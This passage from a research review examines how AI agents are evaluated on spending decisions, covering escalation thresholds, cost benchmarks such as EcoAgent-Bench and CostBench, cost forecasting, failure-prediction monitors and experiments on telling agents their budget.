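A more serious problem is that the solver needs the right probabilities. In the auction example, the agent that bids everything and the agent that always bids $1 tie when cheap clicks turn up half the time. If cheap clicks turn up 80% of the time, the first agent's regret is 0.128 and the second's is 0.008, so the cautious agent is clearly better. At 20%, the regrets are 0.032 and 0.512, and the cautious agent is far worse. An evaluator who gets the odds wrong can therefore rank the agents wrongly, even though the arithmetic is exact.

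Zhang avoids this by stating the odds in the prompt, so the agent and the solver use the same numbers. Wu and colleagues do the same with their tools' reliability. Outside a test, the agent usually has to estimate the odds itself. Judging it by foresight then requires a solver that starts from the same uncertainty, and someone has to specify that uncertainty.

It is also unclear how far the results carry over to open-ended work. Zhang's worlds are short and artificial, and they state the danger of looking explicitly, which real tasks seldom do. A language model drafted the worlds, and other runs of the same model checked them. All 420 checks agreed with the solver, but no human has yet validated the worlds. How often a model makes a mistake also depends on the wording. When Zhang paraphrased the lock rule without changing its meaning, Sonnet's trap reads rose from 56% to 77%, while Luna's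 fell from 39% to 25%. The worlds, the solver, the best policy and the regret of each mistake stayed the same.

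## Does an agent pay more only when paying more is worth it?

Agents can often do the same task in a cheap way or an expensive way. For example, an agent can search its own files or order a deep-research report, and it can answer a question itself or pass it to a stronger model or a person. Paying for the more expensive option is called escalation. A good agent escalates when, and only when, the improvement is worth the price.

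*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) works out where that line falls for a "junior" model that can hand a task to a more reliable "senior" one. Let b be the probability that the junior gets the task right alone, and q the probability that the senior does. Handing over costs γ and a wrong answer costs L. Leaving aside the junior's own running costs, handing over has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q)L and finishing alone has an expected cost of (1 − b)L. The junior should therefore hand over when

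b < q − γ/L.

If the senior is right 95% of the time and charges 2, and an error costs 20, the junior should pay for help when its own chance of being right is below 0.95 − 2/20 = 0.85. A junior with an 80% chance should therefore pay, and one with a 90% chance should not. If the senior charges 10, the threshold drops to 0.45. The rule compares handing over now with never handing over, so it ignores the option of working a little longer before deciding.

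Evaluators rarely know b and q for a realistic task, but they can give the agent a mix of constructed tasks, some where escalation is clearly necessary and some where it is clearly wasteful. If every task needed escalation, an agent that always bought the most expensive help would look excellent.

### Tasks with opposite right answers

*EcoAgent-Bench*, from the software company Atlassian, contains 304 tasks of this sort. Nearly all come from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two public collections of questions that require facts from several documents. Every action has a price in abstract units. A local keyword search costs 18, reading a document 22, a broader web search 70, deep research 260 and paging a human 520. When the agent has to choose a model, the stronger one costs eight times as much as the weaker one.

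| Type of task | Number | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation questions | 115 | Buy deep research, because the local documents lack a necessary fact |
| Model-choice questions | 100 | Buy the stronger model for 50, the weaker one for the other 50 |
| Cheap questions | 72 | Answer from an ordinary search |
| False-premise questions | 10 | Look at the evidence, then decline to answer |
| Questions with attached files | 7 | Buy the stronger model for four, the weaker one for three |

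The Atlassian team checked these labels by experiment. A scripted agent that used only cheap tools had to fail each escalation question, and one that escalated had to solve it. A question counted as needing the stronger model only if the weaker model failed it on all three attempts.

Two of the tasks show the contrast. In one, the agent has a budget of 480 to find which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. The answer, Marvel, is not in the local documents. In the other, the agent has a budget of 90 to find who introduced a 14th-century system of notation, and a local document contains the answer, John Kukuzelis.

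Neither of two scripts, CheapFirst and CopilotFirst, passed both tasks. CheapFirst spent 82 on each task and found Kukuzelis but had to give up on Marvel. CopilotFirst, which always buys deep research, found both. It spent 322 on Marvel, well within budget, but 364 on Kukuzelis, four times the budget for that task.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried the Marvel question with local and web searches, spent 228 units and gave up. It had 252 units left, 8 too few for deep research. Giving up may have been the best choice left, so the mistake was in the earlier searches.

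### What counts as worth it

*EcoAgent-Bench* defines a run's utility in terms of its total spending, C. A correct answer within the budget is worth R − λC, where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight on cost. A wrong answer within the budget is worth −λC, and any run that exceeds the budget is worth minus infinity.

On the Marvel question, CopilotFirst therefore earns R − 322λ and CheapFirst earns −82λ, so escalating is better only if R is greater than 240λ. If the principal values the answer at less than 240λ, the right decision is to give up without escalating, even though the benchmark labels the task "escalation required".

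The headline scores do not measure this because they do not use the utility formula. A run succeeds if the agent gives the right answer, has looked at the evidence and stays within budget, so an agent that spends 470 of its 480 units on the Marvel question scores the same as one that spends 322. The scores therefore show whether an agent can reach the answer within budget, which is only part of spending well.

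The Atlassian team also checked whether its price list was too arbitrary by multiplying or dividing each price by a random factor of up to two. The intended route and the contrasting bad route stayed in the same order by cost in all 50,000 draws for each type of decision. This supports the team's ranking of which route is cheaper, but it does not show that the more expensive route is worth buying.

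### The worse of two scores

The benchmark sorts its task types into an "upgrade" group of 222 tasks and a "save" group of 82, which contains the cheap and false-premise questions. An agent's score is its success rate on the group where it does worse, so it cannot raise this score by being good at only one kind of decision.

| Agent | Upgrade group | Save group | All tasks | Worse group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
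| CheapFirst (script) | 24% | 34% | 26.6% | 23.9% |
| BudgetAware (script) | 50% | 22% | 42.4% | 22.0% |
| CopilotFirst (script) | 100% | 12% | 76.3% | 12.2% |
| RetryLoop (script) | 100% | 0% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 30% | 7% | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 6% | 17.4% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

CopilotFirst has the best average in the table, but it buys deep research for every question that an ordinary search would have answered, and its worse-group score of 12.2% reflects this.

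The three language models did badly for different reasons. Sonnet went over budget on 74% of the cheap questions and Gemini on 99%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average spending, often because it guessed or gave up early. It still spent the most per correct answer, at about 2,460 units compared with 860 for Sonnet (average spending divided by success rate).

*EcoAgent-Bench* sorts such failures into three kinds. An agent makes a selection error when it chooses the wrong kind of action, as GPT-5.4 did by never buying deep research for Marvel. It makes an execution error when it takes a workable route but still gets the answer wrong. It makes a budget error when it answers correctly but spends too much, as CopilotFirst did by spending 364 units on Kukuzelis. The kinds can overlap, since buying deep research for that question was also a selection error. They still help developers decide what to fix,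 because a better research tool won't help an agent that never uses it.

### Can any policy pass?

A test that every policy fails is a poor measure of judgement, so it matters whether a good policy could score well on both groups. The results from the four scripts show that always escalating fails, but not that a sensible mixture would succeed. The scripts can read the correct answer as soon as they reach a step that would reveal it, yet the best of them scores only 23.9%. Their percentages on the save group correspond to 28, 18, 10 and 0 of the 82 tasks, so at least 26 tasks went unsolved even if no two scripts solved the same one.

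The two sample tasks give some reason to think an agent could spend more only when it is worth it. The agent could search locally first for 82 units, which fits the budget of 90. If it found nothing, deep research would bring the total to 342, which fits the budget of 480. Nobody has demonstrated an agent that follows this plan across the benchmark, using only the evidence it can see to decide when to escalate.

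The budgets also hint at the right choice. Tasks of the same type share a budget, and 480 units is enough to buy deep research while 90 is not. An agent that bought deep research whenever its budget allowed would choose correctly in both sample tasks without reading any evidence.

The groups also overlap more than their names suggest. In 53 of the 222 upgrade tasks, the weaker model is good enough, but the budget covers the stronger one, so a script that always escalates still gets 100%. Sorting tasks by their right answer would be cleaner. The costlier action is right in 169 tasks, the cheaper one in 125, and declining to answer in 10.

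Most of the results come from one run per task. The questions also differ between groups, so an agent might do worse on one group because its questions are harder.

Agents that work through a command line, such as Claude Code and Codex, reached much higher worse-group scores, between 44.6% and 53.6%. These scores do not measure how the agents chose among the priced tools, because the agents saw a different price list and the evaluators estimated their cost afterwards from running time and the number of files changed. No run came near the limit on that estimate, so every correct answer counted as a success.

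### Obeying a budget and using it to decide

The Atlassian team gave agents the same tasks with different budgets to test whether they use a budget to make decisions or only stay within it. On the 115 escalation questions, GPT-5.4 had 202, 370 or 644 units, and the route through deep research cost about 322. It should have started buying deep research at 370 units. It bought deep research for no tasks at 202 units, one at 370 and three (2.6%) at 644. In most runs it did not call any tools.

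On the 72 cheap questions, the budgets were 90, 240 and 480 units, and the right choice was to ignore the extra money. All three models spent more as the budget grew. Gemini's average spending rose from 116 to 248 units. It used deep research, which these questions did not need, on one task at each of the two smaller budgets and on 14 tasks (19.4%) at the largest, the only budget big enough to pay for it.

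This test also removes the clue in the original budgets, because questions that need only a cheap search now come with 480 units. GPT-5.4's rise from zero purchases to three could easily be chance, but its failure to make the other 112 is much harder to explain by chance.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in agents that had to decide when to stop searching. When the prompt stated a limit of eight actions, small open models mostly answered on the eighth. When the limit was sixteen, they answered on the sixteenth, made about twice as many tool calls and got no more answers right. They complied with both limits, but when they stopped depended on the limit rather than on what they had found.

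### Agents that know a source has failed and keep using it

Unlike *EcoAgent-Bench*, the same experiment provides a conditional policy that does better than the agents. Zhang and colleagues gave agents a search tool and controlled when it failed. In some runs it worked normally, in some it failed throughout, and in others it recovered after one, two or three useless results. An agent that stops using the tool after the first bad result misses the cases where it would have recovered, while an agent that never stops wastes its whole budget when the tool keeps failing.

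When asked, the agents called a failing tool's results useless at least 97% of the time, but five of the seven rarely acted on that judgement. Claude Haiku 4.5 received five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of those questions at that point. When the researchers made it answer then, it got 114 right from memory.

They then added a software rule that allowed the agent only to answer once it had judged five consecutive results useless. Averaged over all conditions, Haiku's success rate rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. Four open models improved by less. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 63.2% to 65.3% on 100 questions, which could be chance. Where the tool recovered or had never failed, the rule did no appreciable harm in 18 of 20 comparisons. However, the threshold of five suits tools that recover within three failures and would need adjusting for slower ones.

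Zhang and colleagues test whether an agent stops because of the evidence, which a success rate alone cannot show, by comparing two sets of runs at the same step. In the first set, every result so far looked useless to the agent. In the second, the latest result looked useless but an earlier one had looked useful. An agent that stops because of repeated bad results should stop more often in the first set. The open models stopped slightly less often in the first set when deciding on their own, but over 30 percentage points more often under the software rule.

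Telling the agents that each call cost 0.05 and a correct answer earned 1 did not fix this. The small models still waited for the deadline, and Haiku still answered nearly every question regardless of the evidence, though its success rate rose to about the level it reached under the software rule. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) also found that agents failed to weigh exploration against its cost optimally in simple settings, and improved their decisions by giving them estimates of the relevant probabilities.

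In another variant, the agent could switch to a backup search tool that the prompt described as slower and more expensive. When the main tool was broken, two Qwen3 models sensibly switched after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action, and its success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

Larger models can have the same trouble in longer tasks. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked eight frontier models to repair software, then broke something in the working environment. Some faults needed a human's help, such as source files that the agent had no permission to edit, while others went away if the agent tried again. An agent that always or never asks for help will therefore fail on one of the two kinds.

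In the runs that needed outside help, 98.6% of agents gathered enough evidence to know they needed it, usually within the first few steps. Even so, 34.0% kept going until they had used all 80 steps. Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it, and that share fell to 6.7%. However, a few agents now asked for help with faults that a retry would have cleared. The test put no price on the human's time, so it cannot show whether agents would ask too often if help were free to them but expensive for the principal.

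### When the cheapest plan is known

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can find the cheapest successful plan. Every successful plan gives the same result, so the agent never has to decide whether a better result is worth paying more for.

The tasks concern travel, such as choosing a hotel or a restaurant, and have a fixed sequence of steps. Each step has its own tool with a random price between 15 and 25. The agent can also buy bundles that perform several consecutive steps. A bundle costs the sum of its parts plus or minus a small random amount, so some bundles are slightly cheaper than buying the steps separately. No single bundle covers the whole sequence, which leaves 15 ways to complete five steps and 127 ways to complete eight. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest way.

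OpenAI's GPT-5 chose exactly the cheapest plan in 95.5% of five-step tasks and 74.8% of eight-step tasks. The weaker Qwen3-14B fell from 33.5% to 1.6%. In a harder version, all the prices change partway through without notice, and the algorithm recalculates the cheapest plan from the agent's current position. GPT-5 matched that plan only 34.9% of the time under the hardest of these changes.

The models look much worse by these figures than by how much they overspent. A five-step plan costs about 100 units, and GPT-5 overpaid by 0.06 on average. A simple rule that picks the lowest price per step at each point found the cheapest plan only 10.8% of the time but overpaid by just 0.27. On eight-step tasks, which cost about 160, Qwen3-14B almost never found the cheapest plan and overpaid by 0.5. Because the price of a bundle is so close to the price of its parts, a plan can differ from the cheapest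 one at every step and still cost almost the same.

When Liu and colleagues made the random differences between prices larger, the models found the cheapest plan more often, so many of the models' mistakes seem to occur where little money is at stake. Repeated and unnecessary calls wasted more money. DeepSeek V3.1 overpaid by 2.22 units on five-step tasks, but by 0.20 after the researchers excluded runs with such calls.

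They do not report how much agents overspend on the tasks with changing prices. The new prices follow the same formula as the old ones, so an agent that misses a price change probably loses little money there too. A regret score would show whether this is true.

*CostBench* also sets no budget. Liu and colleagues distinguish finding the cheapest way to reach a fixed goal from achieving as much as possible with a fixed amount of money, and they test only the first. Their results therefore cannot show whether an agent would pay more for a better outcome.

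*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where that choice does arise. Software ranks the available tools by relevance, and a controller decides how far down the list to buy before the agent starts. The payoff is 1 if the purchase includes every tool the task needs and 0 otherwise, minus a charge for the total cost. Feng, Zhang and colleagues prove that the controller's regret is the sum of the losses from its wrong decisions to stop or continue, much as step regrets add up to total regret.

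They also prove that choosing tools by relevance alone can lead to the wrong choice when prices differ. In a simplified case where each tool adds value separately, suppose tool X adds 0.6 and costs 6, tool Y adds 0.4 and costs 2, and the principal values each unit of cost at 0.15. Buying X loses 0.3 (0.6 − 0.9) and buying Y gains 0.1 (0.4 − 0.3), although X is more relevant. Feng and colleagues trained a controller that takes prices into account. In live tests on customer-service tasks, it gave the agent an average of 4.4 lookup tools instead of all 7, and the agent succeeded about as often.

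### Trying the same question both ways

Evaluators can also test escalation by running the same question with and without the purchase. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had models answer questions with web search unavailable, required, or optional. This allows comparisons on the same question, which *EcoAgent-Bench* cannot provide because its cheap and expensive tasks use different questions.

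On 500 requests to describe people, places and other entities, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 with compulsory search. These averages are close because search helped on some questions and hurt on others. Picking the better of the two answers to each question after the fact would have scored 0.94, with searches on only 39% of questions. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself whether to search, it scored 0.85, so it gained nothing overall from being able to choose.

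Forcing a model to search can do a lot of harm. When the open model GPT-OSS-120B had to search, its answers got worse on 32% of the 150 questions it had answered well without search, and improved on 44% of the other 350.

Wu and colleagues point out that 0.94 is an upper bound, because no agent sees both answers before choosing. Part of the gap is luck. If search made no difference and every attempt had an independent 85% chance of being right, at least one of two attempts would be right 97.75% of the time. Real attempts at one question are not independent, but the nine-point gap still overstates what better judgement could recover. Repeating each version several times would help separate luck from what better judgement could recover.

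*LEASH* (2026) uses a check that needs fewer resources. It studies a system in which a weak computer-using agent can escalate to a stronger one, and compares the system's escalations with random ones at the same rate. The chosen escalations gave more successes at every rate, so the benefit did not come just from using the stronger model more. Timing also mattered. On the tasks that the system escalated most often, it succeeded 64.6% of the time at $0.67 per task. When the escalation moments were shuffled, success fell to 60.4% and the cost rose to $0.79. Any evaluator who can rerun an agent's tasks could use this comparison. If success stays the same when escalations go to random tasks, the agent is not choosing well which tasks to escalate.

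Training can raise or lower an agent's spending. *E³-Orch* (2026) trained a controller to divide work between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one. During training, the cheap model's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on a set of mathematics problems and fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks. The controller had clearly not learned to always use the same model. But these figures are averages over sets of tasks, so they do not show whether it could pick out a difficult problem in an easy set.

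### Newer models with real bills

Newer tests charge agents for the resources they use on more realistic tasks. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming contest in which tokens, local tests and elapsed time all use up credits from one fixed pool. Frontier agents struggled to balance the three. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests late-2026 models on large data-analysis tasks in which database queries cost money. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score with an average of 82 model calls per task, while Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 197 and Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 250. Muse Spark spent 57% of its query money on tasks where it scored below 5 out of 100.

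Some of that money may have been well spent, since an agent cannot always know in advance that it will fail. *Argo-Bench* does not pair tasks that justify heavy spending with tasks that don't, so it cannot separate reasonable attempts from waste.

Opus gained less from each successive increase in reasoning effort: 17.0 points from low to medium, 5.9 from medium to high, and 4.0 from high to extra-high. Muse's score changed by less than 2 points beyond medium, so paying for more effort than that on these tasks would be hard to justify at almost any price. Moving Opus from high to extra-high is worthwhile only if 4 points are worth more to the principal than the extra reasoning costs.

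## Does an agent know what a task will cost, and does telling it the budget help?

An agent can plan within a budget only if it has some idea of what the rest of the task will cost. On the Marvel question in *EcoAgent-Bench*, GPT-5.4 had too little of its budget left to afford deep research, even though it had a complete price list. Most real tasks don't come with a price list. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that two runs of the same coding task can differ thirtyfold in the tokens they use. The study also asked coding agents to look through a project and estimate how many tokens they would use, instead of doing the work.

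### Forecasting from a recorded run

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents partway through a task can predict the resources they will still need. They first let an agent work without a budget and recorded each turn and the resources it used. Then they showed the same model the recording through the first turn, told it what it had used so far, and asked whether it could still finish within a stated budget. The model had to give a range for the resources it would still need or answer "impossible". They repeated this after every turn except the last and compared each answer with what had happened next. Forecasting also uses tokens, and replaying a finished run keeps those tokens out of the total the model is trying to predict.

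For runs that succeeded, they scored each range from L to H against the true remaining cost R:

score = 1 − (H − L)/R if the range contains R, and 0 if it does not.

The score never goes below 0. Suppose the task will take another 1,000 tokens. A predicted range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8. A range of 700 to 900 scores 0 because it doesn't include 1,000. A range of 500 to 1,500 does include it, but also scores 0 because the range is itself 1,000 tokens wide. Answering "impossible" scores 0 as well.

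This rule can give a model a lower score for reporting its uncertainty accurately. If a task is equally likely to need 500, 1,000 or 1,500 more tokens, a model that answers "500 to 1,500" is always right but scores 0.11 on average, while one that answers "exactly 1,000" is right a third of the time and averages 0.33. The prompt also instructed models to make their ranges as tight as possible, without specifying how often the ranges should contain the true number. A low share of correct ranges is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence on its own.

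Five models forecast costs in four environments. In the puzzle Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets. In Search-R1, it answers questions that may take several searches, and in SWE-bench, it tries to fix reported bugs in real software. In Warehouse, it runs a simulated electronics distributor with limits on money, storage and time. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed, followed by the share of its forecast ranges that contained the true cost. Warehouse has no natural measure of success, so the table gives only the second figure for it.

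| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% / 30% | 76% / 23% | 56% / 46% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 22% | 71% / 37% | 52% / 45% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% / 23% | 54% / 21% | 39% / 9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% / 44% | 68% / 21% | 35% / 36% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% / 7% | 35% / 0% | 7% / 11% | 17% |

Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between succeeding at a task and forecasting a correct range, and conclude that forecasting is largely a separate skill from doing the task. The 15 pairs of figures in the table give a correlation of about 0.44, but it falls close to zero when Qwen3-235B, which was poor at both, is excluded and only the other four models are compared.

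In every environment, every model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it. Some of this may be sensible. If most runs are cheap and a few are extremely expensive, a narrow range around the most likely cost will usually err on the low side. But the models were too optimistic about whether they would finish. On runs that went on to fail, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

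Seeing more of a run did not reliably help. Gemini judged feasibility on Sokoban much better over the whole run than after the first turn alone, but Qwen3-235B judged it much worse over the whole run on SWE-bench. Training improved feasibility judgments. Fine-tuning on examples raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 25.5% to about 90% on Sokoban. Even after further training, though, only 47% of its predicted cost ranges contained the true cost. Other models trained on one task kept between 17% and 36% of their score on another.

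An agent can also predict its token use accurately and still choose its actions badly. This test compares the prediction with the number of tokens the agent went on to use, so an agent that wastes half its tokens gets a perfect score if it predicts the waste exactly. This kind of replay can only check predictions about the run that happened, so it can't show what other actions would have achieved.

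### Forecasts from outside the agent

A separate model can make the forecast instead of the agent. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model on recorded runs to predict how many tokens an agent would use. The model makes its predictions without calling a language model and takes about 33 milliseconds per run on SWE-bench tasks.

The cost of a task is hard to predict largely because agents accumulate text. A language model normally rereads the whole conversation on each call. If an agent opens a 5,000-token file with 20 calls still to go, and the file stays in the conversation, it adds about 100,000 input tokens over those calls. *TokenCast* therefore predicts separately how many calls remain and how much text each stretch of work will add.

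Ouyang and colleagues asked for ranges that should contain the true total 90% of the time, so a lower rate indicates overconfidence. Before the task began, the agents' ranges contained the total 52.7% of the time and *TokenCast*'s 82.0%, though *TokenCast*'s ranges were more than twice as wide. After each completed call, when both predicted only the remaining cost, the agents' ranges contained it 77.0% of the time and *TokenCast*'s 91.2%.

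When the outside forecaster predicted a single cost figure before a run started, its error was 2.2% larger than the best rival method's, averaged over four sets of tasks and six agent models. Once calls had been completed, its error was 27.8% smaller than the best rival's. It seems that much of a run's cost is hard to foresee at the outset, and that agents' forecasts go wrong mainly by understating this uncertainty. On unfamiliar types of task, *TokenCast* did worse than the agents' own forecasts until it had 20 tasks of the new type to learn from.

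### Stopping runs that will fail

One use for a forecast is to stop a run as soon as the agent calls it impossible. Lin and colleagues calculated from their recorded runs that this rule would have saved between 28% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens used in failed runs, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The savings were generally largest on Warehouse, ranging from 42% to 91%. But the researchers set a cash target and resource limits for each recorded Warehouse run so that half the runs would fall short, and some targets were far out of reach. The SWE-bench result is more convincing for practical work. The rule saved between 7% and 51% there, and no model raised a false alarm in 512 checks. On Search-R1, four of the five models saved almost nothing because most runs ended within a few turns.

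Between 2.2% and 6.6% of checks were false alarms, depending on the model, but an operator cares about how many runs are wrongly stopped. If an agent faces ten checks and each has an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, the rule would stop 26% of the runs that would have succeeded. The actual loss of success was much smaller, so the false alarms must have clustered in a few runs.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 50 of them fail. A rule that saves half the cost of the failed runs saves $25. If it also loses three successes, it comes out ahead only when a success is worth less than about $8.33. If a success is worth $100, the rule loses $300 to save $25. A rule that stops whenever a task is judged "impossible" ignores both the value of a success and the cost of finishing. A better rule would continue only when the chance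 of success, multiplied by its value, exceeds the expected cost of finishing. Under that rule, an agent with a 10% chance of earning $50 should continue if finishing costs $3 and stop if it costs $8, however much it has already spent.

Other researchers have built separate monitors to predict failure. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses signals from inside the language model after each early turn. With a setting that keeps 90% of the runs that would have succeeded, it cut the tokens generated by up to 60.2% in one simulated environment and up to 54.9% in another. *StopLoss* (2026) trains its monitor on short stretches of actions and results, so it does not need access to the model's internals.

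*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) tested a trained monitor that stops runs early. On software tasks, the monitor saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of all tokens, but it also stopped about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. With one model, it saved 20.4%, while a rule based only on how long the run had lasted saved 11.4%. For that model, more than half of the saving did not require judging what the agent was doing.

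A monitor can also look skilful because it recognises hard tasks. If agents succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, a monitor can predict most failures from the task description alone. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how much of a monitor's skill remains when it compares good and bad runs of the same task by the same model. Recognising a hard task helps the principal decide whether to start it, while recognising a bad run helps the principal decide whether to abandon it and try again.

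### Telling the agent its budget

Many operators tell an agent its budget, assuming it will then spend more carefully. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, using 5,835 runs and two open models. They expected that telling an agent its budget would help, and they fixed their protocol and main comparison before the main runs.

Each task was a short Python program with a bug. The agent submitted a complete corrected program, saw how many hidden tests the program passed, and could try again, up to a total of ten attempts. The main part of the experiment ran Qwen3-Coder-30B four times on each of 136 tasks in each of five conditions. The medium cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Software ended the run when the next attempt would not fit within the cap.

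In one condition, the prompt stated the budget and the software enforced it. In another, the software enforced the same cap, but the prompt instead contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length saying that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Average tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no added sentence | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
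| No cap, but budget stated | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Silent cap | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Cap and irrelevant sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Cap and budget announced | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

The irrelevant sentence works like a placebo in a drug trial, showing whether an extra sentence affects performance regardless of what it says. Agents that knew about the cap had a solve rate 4.4 percentage points higher than agents under a silent cap (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1), which on its own would have suggested that the announcement helped. But the irrelevant sentence raised the rate by 7.2 points (4.0 to 10.5). Language models are sensitive to small changes in their prompts, and almost any extra sentence may have been enough to raise the rate.

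Announcing the budget lowered the success rate by 2.8 points compared with the placebo (interval −6.2 to +0.7). This result is compatible with a modest harm, no effect or a very small benefit, but it rules out a gain of 10 points, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Under a tighter cap that allowed about one attempt, the difference was −4.2 points (−8.1 to −0.2), but this was one of several secondary comparisons and the interval is not adjusted for them. In a smaller test, a countdown of the remaining tokens after each turn did no better than a neutral line of text (58.0% solved versus 58.7%).

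These results rely on a single irrelevant sentence, which mentioned evaluations and may itself have changed the model's behaviour. If it did, the comparison understates the effect of the announcement. Nabi and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with a range of irrelevant sentences.

Stating the budget without enforcing it did little to constrain the model, and the average run used six times the stated amount. About a quarter of the runs in each uncapped condition ran until they reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and these runs account for most of the tokens used. The cap reduced the tokens used per solved task about twelvefold, mainly by ending such runs early.

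The result may not extend far beyond this setting. The second model, Qwen3-4B, solved 11.1% of its tasks without a cap and none in 108 capped runs, so its results could not show whether knowing the budget helps or hurts. The main model could only choose between writing a better program and writing a shorter one. It could not choose between tools that used more or less of the budget, or decide how many files to read. Knowing the budget can improve only the decisions that depend on it, and longer tasks contain many more of those.

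Newer models do not obviously use budget information well on longer tasks either. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours and 5 million tokens to process millions of records, for example by extracting product details from shop listings. Handling each record with a language model would have far exceeded these limits, so the agents had to build something that used fewer resources, such as a small specialised model. They knew both limits and that reaching either would end the run, and they could check what remained at any time.

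Even so, 21 of the 60 runs hit the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required output. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it needed to watch the budget. It then started a script that called the model for thousands of records, and the budget soon ran out. Since every agent had the same information, the experiment cannot show whether the information helped, but it was clearly not enough to keep every run within the limit.

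Companies offer both advisory and enforced budgets. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory limit for Claude, which sees a running countdown intended to help it set priorities and "finish gracefully". *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes an enforced spending limit that pauses a session and keeps its files, so the user can raise the limit and continue. A pause can be much less harmful than the cap in the program-repair experiment, which ended the run for good and discarded any answer that arrived over the limit.

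*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) is more optimistic about budget awareness. Its search agent, BATS, tracks its remaining budget, but it also plans, checks its answers and starts new attempts. To isolate the effect of budget awareness, an experimenter would have to replace the budget information with a placebo and keep everything else the same.

### Mandate loss and choice loss

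When an agent under a budget does badly, either the budget was too small or the agent used it poorly. The two explanations call for different remedies, since the principal can fix the first by relaxing the mandate but needs a better agent to fix the second. Let V_free be the value of the best policy with no limits, V* the value of the best permitted policy, and V(π) the value of the agent's policy. Then

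V_free − V(π) = (V_free − V*) + (V* − V(π)).

The first bracket is the mandate loss, which even a perfect agent would incur. The second is the choice loss, which is the agent's regret.

In the example with three reports, an unlimited buyer would take all of them, for a value of 22. The best purchase for $10 is worth 13, and an agent that buys only report A gets 9. The total loss of 22 − 9 = 13 consists of a mandate loss of 9 and a choice loss of 4. The split changes with the limit, even if the agent always buys A and stops:

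| Spending limit | Best permitted value | Mandate loss | Choice loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| $10 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| $11 | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| $16 | 22 | 0 | 13 |

A principal who raises this agent's limit gains nothing, because every reduction in mandate loss becomes choice loss.

The example also shows why an evaluator cannot measure mandate loss by removing a cap and comparing results. This agent delivers 9 with a $10 cap and 9 without one, so the cap appears to have no effect, although a perfect agent would deliver 9 more without it. In general, the change in an agent's results when the cap is removed equals the mandate loss plus the agent's regret with the cap, minus its regret without it. Here that is 9 + 4 − 13 = 0.

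The same problem affects the program-repair experiment. The silent cap lowered the success rate by 20 points, but nobody knows the best result possible with 1,532 tokens. Every task has a known correct program, and the cap allows at least one attempt, so a perfect programmer could presumably solve nearly all the tasks on the first try. The mandate loss would then be almost zero, and nearly all the agent's failures would be due to its choices. Regret compares the agent with that perfect programmer, which is not very informative about a small model that cannot program perfectly.

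A principal might instead want to know the best this model could do under the cap. The experiment gives only a lower limit. With the irrelevant sentence, the same model solved 60.7% of the tasks under the same cap. The sentence changed the agent's policy but not its mandate, so the model could have solved at least 7.2 percentage points more of the tasks than the silent agent did, give or take the uncertainty in that estimate. The best prompt might improve on this a lot or hardly at all.

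Sonthalia and colleagues came closer to separating the two losses. They repeated the 21 runs that had hit the token limit, stating the same budget but letting the runs continue past it. Some results improved greatly. On detecting AI-written text, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But of all 60 runs, 47 still did clearly worse than the same model answering records one at a time, down from 48.

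The researchers repeated only runs that had hit the cap, including all eight that had delivered nothing usable. Because results vary by chance from run to run, the average would probably have risen somewhat even with the cap still in place. Repeating the same runs with the cap on would show by how much.

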